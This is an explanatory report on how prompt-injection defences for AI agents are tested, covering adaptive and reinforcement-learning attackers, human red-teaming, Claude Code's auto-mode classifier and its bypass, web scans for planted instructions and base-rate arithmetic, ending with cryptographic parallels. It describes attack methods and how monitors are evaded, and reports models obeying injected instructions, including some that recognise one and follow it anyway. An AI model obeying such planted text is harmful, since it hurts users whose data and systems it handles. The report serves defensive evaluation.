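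Meta-SecAlign, the eighth defence on this benchmark, is a version of the open model Llama-3.3-70B with extra training. It lowered the success rate of the fixed attacks from 35% to 5%, a sevenfold reduction, but the search attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 96%. The median number of attempts rose from 14 to 37, which is a real gain, but an automated attacker can easily make 37 attempts.

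Nasr and colleagues attacked the other four defences with reinforcement learning, on different benchmarks. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks. It succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on known attacks, and against Data Sentinel, which checks whether suspect text distracts a model from repeating a secret key.

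Fixed attacks can also fail to show whether a defence helps. On GPT-5 Mini, AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded, with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence.

The human attackers broke every challenge, although the organisers hadn't told them about the defences. People and the search attack tried the same 29 scenarios. The people collectively broke all 29, while the search attack broke 69%. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search attack.

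Most human attempts failed, so the success rate per attempt could still make a broken defence look good. In one scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the success rate of human attempts from 11.1% to 0.4%. Some people still got past the defence despite this 28-fold reduction.

These results have limits, several of which Nasr and colleagues point out. They followed each defence's original test procedure, so the rates don't show which of the 12 is best. Comparing people with automated attackers is also difficult, because people differ in skill and an automated attempt costs much less. The team assumed that attackers have ample computing power, because they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. The rates therefore don't predict how often a typical attacker would succeed.

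The team also left out systems in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text. Their design would have blocked the attacks in most of the scenarios, though such systems can handle only some kinds of task. Adaptive attacks got past the filters, but Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Newer defences that hold up better

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training Qwen3.6-27B to resist prompt injection. Its main benchmark, SEP, hides an extra instruction in a piece of text and checks whether the model follows it. The paper uses both fixed attacks and PISmith, which trains a separate attacker model against each defended model.

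| Training method | SEP, fixed attacks | SEP, trained attacker | AgentDojo, fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks more than threefold but barely changed that of the trained attacker. The number of attempts explains little of this difference, because both SEP columns report scenario-level rates over a similar number of attempts, six for the fixed attacks and ten for the trained attacker.

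SecOPD, the team's own method, trains a model to respond as if an injected instruction weren't there. During training, the model answers a request that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model sees the same request without the injection and scores each word of the answer by how likely the copy would have been to write it. Training reinforces the likely words and discourages the unlikely ones. Meta-SecAlign and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, instead score each answer as a whole, which gives an unclear signal when an answer serves both the user and the attacker.

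Someone choosing a defence from the AgentDojo column would have picked GRPO and seen little difference between SecOPD and Meta-SecAlign. Against the trained attacker, SecOPD was clearly the best. The two columns cover different kinds of task, which may explain part of the change in ranking.

Chen and colleagues used adversarial training instead. For each training example, an automated attacker made 240 attempts to find the strongest attack on a small Llama model, which then learned to resist it. The team reused these attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B. In the 800-attempt AgentDojo test, the attacker succeeded in 7 of the 80 scenarios, compared with 63 under Meta-SecAlign. This ninefold reduction is better evidence of security than Meta-SecAlign's 12-fold reduction on fixed attacks, because the attacker could respond to the defence.

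Results on fixed attacks can also vary a lot between studies. Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 2.9% for Meta-SecAlign on SEP's fixed attacks, about a tenth of the 28.9% that Peng and colleagues found with the same base model. The two teams used slightly different judging rules, but the reason for such a large gap isn't clear. Both report 94.0% for the trained attacker.

The history of image classifiers is a reason to be cautious about the new defences, because the people who built these defences also tested them. PISmith's attacker started from a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a larger model might do better. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may break their model.

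*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a defence that withstands adaptive attacks. The agent reasons about whether each action serves the user's task, and none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time. Against older defences on a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack had an average success rate of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. However, the team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

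### One round or fifteen

A model can also look secure because a test stops too early. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by having each model attack itself and the other two in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the target's earlier responses, but the target started afresh each round, as in a new conversation.

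| Target | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

After one round the three models looked almost equally secure, but after 15 rounds attackers had succeeded against Gemini about twice as often as against Opus. The success rate was still rising when the test ended. In an earlier abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher 15-round rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

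Some of this rise comes from making more attempts. To isolate the effect of learning, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts in three scenarios, with or without access to their earlier attempts and the target's responses. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see this history and in none when they could not.

The choice of attacker also mattered. Against Opus, an attacker based on Opus succeeded in 14.3% of contests and one based on GPT-5.4 in 2.9%. That fivefold difference is larger than any between the three targets. Models sometimes refuse to write attacks, so some of the difference may reflect willingness rather than skill.

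Jain and colleagues also tested a simple defence, a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, it reduced successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270, but the effect varied widely. When the attacker faked an official decision, successes fell from 13 of 45 to none, while attempts to extract a password still succeeded in 18 of 45 cases, the same as without the defence. An attacker who can choose between these goals will go for the password.

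### Degrees of adaptation

Attackers can adapt to different degrees. A transferred attack is adapted to a model other than the target. An attacker who can query the target can do better, and one who also has the target's weights can calculate which changes are likely to help.

Jain and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between models by replaying 62 sequences of messages that had succeeded against one of the three models. The unchanged sequences worked again on the same model 67.2% of the time, but on the other two models only 11.8% of the time. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

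Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on a Llama model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker has such a description, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography.

Attacks developed against an older model are a harder test of its successor than an old list of attacks that work on few current models, but they still miss weaknesses that only the successor has.

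### Attackers with few tries and little knowledge

Developers can object that these tests give attackers advantages they would lack in practice. A real attacker may get only one chance before the victim notices, and may not know what the agent is doing when it reads the planted text. Chen and colleagues make the second point about their own test, where the attacker knows the user's request and the surrounding data.

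A public challenge offers some support for this objection. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an open invitation to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. The assistant's only special protection was a few lines of instructions. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails. They posed as administrators, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages, but the secrets never leaked.

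These attackers had hardly any feedback. Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply, because answering every email would have cost too much, so the attackers couldn't see which attempts came close. The assistant also had unusual warning. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that it was probably the target of a security exercise. At first it processed emails in batches, and obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the emails that followed. Irarrázaval later gave each email a fresh context.

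The same model, Opus 4.6, did much worse when attackers could see its responses. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a coding assistant has access to another user's password. Attackers got Opus 4.6 to reveal it in 9 of 15 contests, and in 38 of 60 when the researchers ran more contests with Opus as the attacker. None of the first 15 contests ended in round one. The two tests aren't equivalent, because the coding assistant was already answering the attacker, while the email assistant first had to break its rule against replying. Still, the contrast suggests that lack of feedback was one reason 6,000 emails failed. Irarrázaval also considers 20 emails with replies more dangerous than 20 separate attempts.

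The objection is strongest for a private system that attackers can't copy and whose owner watches for repeated attempts. A record of earlier attacks can help such a system. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 17 of 54 contests against targets that had a record of earlier rounds, compared with 31 of 54 against targets that had no record.

A defence is weaker in a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise hundreds of times on their own copy without the victim noticing, then use only the attack that worked. Replayed attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time, which suggests that such an attack will often work again on the same model, although the victim's files, settings and task may differ from the attacker's.

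### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on August 7 that an automated check would replace most requests for the user's permission in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic had commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and none succeeded against Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's own coding agent with a similar check.

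Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't train on them. But Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then transferred them to newer models. The test therefore didn't measure how Opus 5 would do against an attacker who practised on Opus 5. Even for transferred attacks, no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, but by the rule of three, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be breakable.

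The zero is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the attacks rarely succeeded without it. Their average success rate against the Claude models was only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that figure covers the same three models.

In a separate, more direct test of the check, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier one had caught. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were designed to find faults and that the miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

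The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) welcomed auto mode as an improvement on constant requests for permission but asked for more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code with Opus 5 in auto mode, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He tried three variants five times each, with success rates of 60% to 80%.

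With so few runs, the success rate is very uncertain. Four successes in five runs, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. But a few successes are enough to show that an attack exists, which hundreds of failures can't rule out.

Rehberger's result doesn't contradict the commissioned test because, as Willison later noted, his attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, the type Trajectory Labs had tested. The distinction affects how to interpret the 0 out of 720, but a user whose computer runs an attacker's code is harmed either way. By Rehberger's account, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed and was a convenience feature, not a security guarantee. The company had written in its August announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and had advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

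## From a failure rate to the number of real incidents

The harm that attacks on an AI system do in a month depends on four quantities:

expected harm = inputs processed × share that are attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × average harm per success

The expected number of incidents is the number of inputs multiplied by the fraction that are attacks and the fraction of attacks that succeed. An input can be anything a model reads, such as a user's message, an email or a web page. If an assistant reads 100 million inputs a month, 1% of them are attacks and 0.6% of attacks succeed, there will be about 6,000 successful attacks a month.

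A benchmark estimates only the attack success rate, and only for the mix of attacks in the test. It can't show how much a model will read or how much of that will be hostile, and it usually counts every success equally.

Successful attacks differ enormously in how much harm they do. One injection might only make a summary sound silly. At the other extreme, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and used one of its internal AI tools in the process, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026). That operation was much broader than a prompt injection, but the loss equals that from 6.3 million incidents costing $1,000 each.

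### When exposure grows

Suppose an assistant receives 1 million hostile inputs a month and 0.6% of them succeed, causing 6,000 incidents. A new model lowers the success rate to 0.1%, but hostile inputs rise to 10 million a month over the same period. There are now 10,000 incidents a month, two thirds more than before, even though the developer can accurately report a sixfold reduction in the attack success rate.

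Incidents rise whenever the number of hostile inputs grows by a larger factor than the success rate falls. That number can grow because people use the assistant more, because a larger share of what it reads is hostile, or both. Five times as much use and twice the hostile share would produce the tenfold growth in this example.

Although the number of incidents rose, the new model prevented 50,000 that the old one would have allowed. With the old model, the same 10 million hostile inputs would have caused 60,000 incidents. At the old level of exposure, the new model would have prevented only 5,000.

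The comparison is less favourable if exposure grew because of the improvement. People may give a more robust agent more work and check it less. Anthropic reported that Team and Enterprise users of Claude Code's auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. If hostile inputs also rose by 25%, a sixfold reduction in the success rate would still cut incidents by a factor of 4.8. Permissions could matter more than volume, because letting an agent start making payments may raise the harm per successful attack by far more than a factor of six.

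### When attackers change their methods

The success rate itself can change after a test, even if the model doesn't, because attackers can switch to methods that still work. Suppose attackers have two methods, A and B, and each succeeds 0.6% of the time against the old model. Against the new model, A succeeds 0.02% of the time and B 0.42%. On a benchmark where 80% of the attacks use A, the overall rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. The table shows how this sixfold reduction shrinks as attackers move to B.

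| Share of attacks that use B | Success rate, new model | Relative reduction | Successes per 10 million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10% | 6.0 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.22% | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 80% | 0.34% | 1.8 | 34,000 |
| 100% | 0.42% | 1.4 | 42,000 |

The overall reduction can even be smaller than the reduction for every kind of attack. Without safeguards and with thinking enabled, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a 12.6-fold lower attack success rate than Opus 4.8 in coding and an 8.5-fold lower rate in browser use. If 90% of attacks target coding agents and 10% target browser agents, these results imply that the overall success rate falls from 9.5% to 0.87%, almost 11-fold. If attackers reverse those shares after Opus 5 replaces Opus 4.8, the new rate is 3.4% and the reduction is only 2.8-fold, because browser attacks still succeed more often than coding attacks.

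Attackers can't always switch so easily. Someone who wants to reach a company's coding agent gains nothing from an attack on browsers, and a new method takes time to learn. But a developer can't assume that the mix of attacks will stay as it was during the test. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you solve and move on from, partly because AI products keep gaining new sources of content and more autonomy.

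### One planted text, many victims

The formula gives an average, and the number of incidents in a given month can be far from it. As Anthropic points out, a single text on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker targeting anyone in particular.

Suppose 10,000 agents read a page with a planted instruction, and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it. The expected number of incidents is 10. If the agents' responses are independent, the actual number will usually be between 4 and 17. Now suppose instead that one planted text in 1,000 works on every agent and the rest work on none. The average is still 10 incidents per text, but any given text causes either 10,000 incidents or none.

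Real agents fall between these two cases. Copies of the same model share its weaknesses, but they have different tasks, settings and permissions, and their responses vary from run to run. With this many agents, even a weak correlation of 0.03 raises the standard deviation (how far results typically are from the average) from about 3 incidents to about 55.

Using models from several developers helps less than one might hope. In the competition that CAISI helped analyse, some families of attack worked across many scenarios and models, possibly because the models shared weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

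Because failures are correlated across agents, quiet periods are weak evidence of security. Months without an incident may only mean that nobody has yet planted a text that works. The total number of victims is also a poor measure of progress, because one successful text can dominate the count for a year, so it would help to count separate campaigns as well. Correlation also helps defenders, because when they discover a text that works, they can block it for every agent at once.

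### False alarms when attacks are rare

Many products run a detector over what a model reads and block anything suspicious or ask the user about it. Developers usually describe a detector by its detection rate, the share of attacks that set off an alarm, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that do. The share of alarms that are real depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are attacks.

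People often ignore the base rate when they interpret an alarm, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because false positives from the many healthy people far outnumber the true positives.

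Axelsson applied this reasoning to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

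With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. But if detection stays perfect and the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only 2% of alarms are real.

The same happens with prompt injections. Suppose 10 inputs in a million are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of them with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In a million inputs, it raises about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of alarms are real. The table shows the results for 60 million inputs, which contain 600 attacks, and how two possible improvements would change them.

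| Detector | Missed attacks | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 6 | 60,000 | 0.98% |
| Six times fewer missed attacks | 1 | 60,000 | 0.99% |
| Six times fewer false alarms | 6 | 10,000 | 5.6% |

A sixfold cut in missed attacks is worthwhile because it prevents five of every six that used to get through, but it hardly changes the chance that an alarm is real. A sixfold cut in false alarms raises that chance nearly sixfold but prevents no further attacks.

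For a user whose agent reads 500 inputs a day, this detector would raise a false alarm every two days and a real one about every 200 days. If the product blocks suspicious content automatically, each false alarm blocks a legitimate page or email. If it shows the user a warning instead, false alarms use up the user's attention. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how this creates a dilemma for companies, because investigating every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

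People tend to start ignoring alarms that are often false. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships which suggests that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem, "approval fatigue", in which users of a coding agent that keeps asking for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably for safe commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

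A controlled study gives more direct evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to work with the agent and inserted a dangerous command into the permission requests partway through each session. Participants caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode's automated check caught 89%. The results show how quickly people stop reading warnings that are nearly always harmless, although permission requests are not attack alarms.

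A second check can make alarms more informative. Suppose each alarm goes to another detector that also catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. If the two detectors' errors are independent, about 10 false alarms and 10 real ones remain per million inputs, so half are real. Together, the two checks miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%. In practice, their errors are unlikely to be independent, because an article that quotes a prompt injection to explain it could easily set off both.

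### How common prompt injections are on the web

Researchers who count prompt injections on the web face the same base-rate problem. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They used an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The search produced 27,860 matches, and manual review confirmed 12,075 as real injections. Many of the rest were tutorials, documentation or news about prompt injection.

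The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. They were concentrated on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), so an agent's exposure depends heavily on where it browses. Website operators had placed about four fifths of the injections themselves. Most of the others were in material such as job postings and marketplace listings, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user contributions.

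The team added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows their apparent purposes, and some injections had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Produce random or endless text |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | Don't reuse personal or copyrighted material |
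| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a given word in the response |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task |
| Manipulating reputations | 1,521 | Recommend a product or give a good review |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal secrets or hidden instructions |

The base rate depends on what counts as an attack. About 8 pages per million contained some kind of injection, but only 10 pages in the whole collection, or fewer than one in 100 million, contained an attempt to steal data.

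Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey these texts. They gave 13 models 100 of the injected pages, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. Small open models followed the injection in 4.2% of trials, and closed-weight commercial models in 0.6% (5 of 800). Across all models, injections succeeded 3.9% of the time when the page was plain text and 0.2% when the model received the full server response. Plain text hides clues that an instruction was invisible to human readers. However, about a quarter of the full-response trials ended in an error, mainly because the text was too long for some models, so part of the difference comes from these errors rather than from resistance.

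Multiplying the two figures for commercial models, 8 pages per million and 0.6%, gives about one obeyed injection for every 20 million pages read. A service whose agents read a billion pages a day would still have about 50 obeyed injections a day, though most would be harmless.

This estimate applies to pages drawn at random from the archive, but agents don't choose pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, which suggests that ordinary browsing is safer. However, attackers can raise the risk by manipulating search results so that agents are more likely to find their pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that did this, both discovered by the security company Zscaler. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency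 service.

For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google also searched Common Crawl and again found that most matches were harmless texts about prompt injection. The real injections were mostly pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or promote a business, and instructions for AI agents to stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were unsophisticated. Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but did not publish a count.

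If that growth continued, the number of hostile pages would increase sixfold in about 19 months. That would cancel out a sixfold reduction in attack success, even if people used agents no more than before. Two snapshots three months apart don't establish a trend, but Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

### Confirmed incidents and undercounting

These scans count planted instructions but can't show how many agents obeyed them, because that happens in private sessions that outside researchers can't observe. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first observed case of an injection used to evade AI-based review of advertisements. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found injections on live websites. These cases show that attackers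 do use such injections, but we can't calculate a rate from them, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed.

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their method looked for known phrases, so it could miss new wording, other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl leaves out most pages behind a login, and neither scan covered private email or documents. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

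Undercounting distorts a trend only if the share of incidents that investigators catch changes. The official count can then fall while real incidents rise. For example, if real incidents rise from 6,000 to 10,000 while the share caught falls from half to a quarter, the official count drops from 3,000 to 2,500. Better detection can also make a stable threat appear to grow.

Records can also understate the success rate, because successful attacks are often harder to notice than failed ones. A model that recognises an injection may warn the user, but it is unlikely to do so if it mistakes the injection for a legitimate instruction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the company notices 90% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. It will record 810 failures and 20 successes, a success rate of 2.4% instead of 10%. A warning also doesn't prove that the attack failed. In six of Khodayari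 and colleagues' trials, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

The 0.6% success rate for commercial models may be too low for a similar reason. It comes from attacks that researchers could find by searching for well-known phrases, which are also the easiest for developers to train against.

### Test sets and ordinary traffic

Developers acknowledge that their tests differ from ordinary use. In an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI repeated its earlier warning about its tests of forbidden content. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed more attention to real traffic, arguing that for most kinds of forbidden content, whether bad answers are rare in practice matters more than whether a determined user can force one.

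Representative samples work less well for prompt injection. If 10 inputs in a million are attacks, a random sample of 100,000 inputs will contain one on average, which is too few to estimate how often attacks succeed. Developers therefore need concentrated sets of attacks to measure the success rate and samples of real traffic to measure how common attacks are. The attacks in the test set may still differ from those in real traffic, much as malware in a laboratory test may differ from what customers encounter. Microsoft once examined that gap for malware using data from its own customers.

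Some differences make tests harsher than real use. Anthropic calls the threat model behind its tests of Opus 5 "deliberately permissive", since attackers get more practice and more attempts than they usually would in practice. Its browser test also included only environments where the attack always reaches the model. If only one in ten of the injections on the pages a real agent visits reached the model, the 3.7% attack success rate against Opus 5 without safeguards would fall to 0.37% per injection.

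Many existing injections would never reach an agent that works from screenshots. About 70% of those that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code.

Allowances like these lower the estimated rate for both models, but they change the ratio between the two rates only if they affect one model more than the other. If a tenth of planted texts reach each model, a sixfold reduction remains sixfold. The reduction is smaller if the new model processes more of each page, because more planted texts then reach it.

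### When a lower rate does mean fewer incidents

If exposure, the mix of attacks and the harm per success stay the same, cutting the success rate sixfold also cuts expected harm sixfold. At 1 million hostile inputs a month, for example, incidents could fall from 6,000 to 1,000. A company that uses an agent for the same work on the same kinds of pages can reasonably expect this sort of benefit from a better model if the tested attacks resemble the ones it faces.

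The mix of injections does seem fairly stable for much of what is on the web today. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. Text planted a year ago can't adapt to a new model, so a test on these templates should predict quite well how a model will respond to them.

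Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because attackers look for the few that still work and one success can be enough to steal someone's data. This argument is strong for attackers who search for weaknesses in a particular product. It is much weaker for injections in old text that nobody is revising, where the same filter would stop 99 of every 100 that would otherwise have worked. Attackers who target a particular product are the smaller group but probably cause more of the serious harm, so a company with valuable secrets should give Willison's argument more weight than someone who uses an agent to summarise news.

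A lower success rate can also reduce the number of attacks, because attackers, as Google notes, weigh costs against benefits. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker $1 and each success brings in $500. At a success rate of 0.6%, an attempt brings in $3 on average, which is more than it costs. At 0.1%, it brings in only 50 cents, so the attacker may give up, and incidents would then fall proportionally more than the benchmark success rate. However, Google expects AI to make attacks cheaper, and it expects agents to be more valuable targets as they become more capable. If the cost of an attempt fell to 10 cents, the attack would be profitable again even at the lower success rate.

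## How cryptographic security claims were framed and overturned

Cryptographers usually measure security by the work factor, which is the computation, time or money that the best known attack needs. They normally express it in bits. A cipher has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

Rating keys by the percentage of attacks they resist would hide the difference between a weak key and a strong one. A 40-bit key resists more than 99.9999999% of random guesses, but a computer that makes a billion guesses a second can try every key in 18 minutes. A 128-bit key also resists practically every guess, and the same computer would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

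### What a claim specifies

A security level in bits means little unless the claim also states the attacker's goal and powers. With a digital signature, the holder of a secret key marks a message so that anyone can check who sent it. A typical claim of 128-bit security is that an attacker who can get signatures on any messages they like still needs at least 2^128 operations to forge a signature on a new one. Unlike a benchmark success rate, which describes only the attacks in the benchmark, this claim covers every method of attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. A single method that takes fewer operations therefore refutes it.

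Designers also assume that the attacker knows how the system works. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it, a rule now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Only the key has to stay secret. Users can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a design across an army or the internet takes years. Publishing the design also lets outsiders look for faults before anyone relies on it.

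The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards, decides in advance how much work breaking a new scheme must take. Its benchmarks are based on AES, the most widely used cipher. NIST estimates that finding an AES key of 128, 192 or 256 bits takes 2^143, 2^207 or 2^272 gates (elementary logic operations), and a new scheme at the corresponding level must be at least as hard to break. An attack that takes less work than the benchmark counts as a break even if it is infeasible to run. *Full-Key Recovery and Forgery from One MQOM v2.1 Signature* (2026) describes such an attack, which recovers the whole secret key from a single signature with less work than the benchmark at all three levels, although at the middle level it succeeds only 50% to 58% of the time.

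### Passing a fixed set of tests

Cryptography has static test suites too, for checking random number generators. Computers make keys from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. NIST publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests. The simplest counts ones and zeros. A million random bits should contain about 500,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 500, so at the usual 1% threshold a sequence fails if the count is off by more than about 1,290. Other tests check for long runs, repeated patterns and other irregularities.

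A random number generator can pass all 15 tests in the suite and still be unsafe for making keys. The Mersenne Twister, the default generator in Python and several other programming languages, passes them all. But anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can calculate every later one, because each output is a simple function of earlier ones.

A starker case is a generator that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES, using a key the attacker knows. Its output will pass any practical statistical test, since a failure would reveal a flaw in AES, yet the attacker can predict all of it. NIST warns in the suite's documentation that "statistical testing cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis", the study of how to break ciphers.

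Cryptographers call a pseudorandom generator secure only if it passes every feasible test, including tests nobody has written. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator meets this standard if no feasible program can use the output so far to predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. No finite set of tests can establish that a generator meets this condition, so confidence has to come from mathematical argument and from failed attempts to break the generator.

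### RSA-129

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the RSA encryption system in 1977. It uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor it into those primes can read the messages. Martin Gardner introduced RSA in *Scientific American* that August, under the title "A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years to break". The column included a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and a $100 prize for reading it. Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years with the best known method and the fastest computers.

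Seventeen years later, in April 1994, Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors and the message, "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage". About 600 volunteers had run the calculation on some 1,600 computers for eight months. It took about 1.6 × 10^17 instructions, or 5,000 MIPS-years (a MIPS-year is a year's work for a machine that executes a million instructions per second).

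Better methods and faster computers explain less of the error than one might expect. In their own paper, published in 1978, the inventors estimated the work needed to factor a number n with the fastest method they knew as:

e^√(ln n × ln ln n)

For 129 digits, the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 operations, or 19,000 years at a million operations per second. An operation isn't the same as an instruction, but the estimate is within a factor of four of what the volunteers needed. They did thousands of machine-years of work in eight months by using many machines at once. For 125 digits, the formula gives about 11,000 years, so the figure of 40 quadrillion years was trillions of times too high even for the methods known in 1978.

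The formula still describes the same family of methods well. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) reports factoring seven numbers of 100 to 155 digits on graphics processors (GPUs) with a quadratic sieve, the kind of method the volunteers used. The computation needed grew roughly as the formula raised to the power 1.04, where 1 would be an exact match. Numbers of up to 120 digits needed only one GPU.

The RSA system survived because users could choose longer numbers. The inventors recommended 200 digits, and a team factored a number of that length in 2005. The 2,048-bit keys in common use today have 617 digits. The claim that failed in 1994 was about one key size, and most of the error was in the estimate.

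### The Merkle-Hellman knapsack

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's system, published in 1978, failed much more completely. It relies on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The problem is easy if each number is larger than the sum of those before it, as in 2, 5, 9, 20. Taking the largest number that still fits at each step breaks 31 into 20, 9 and 2.

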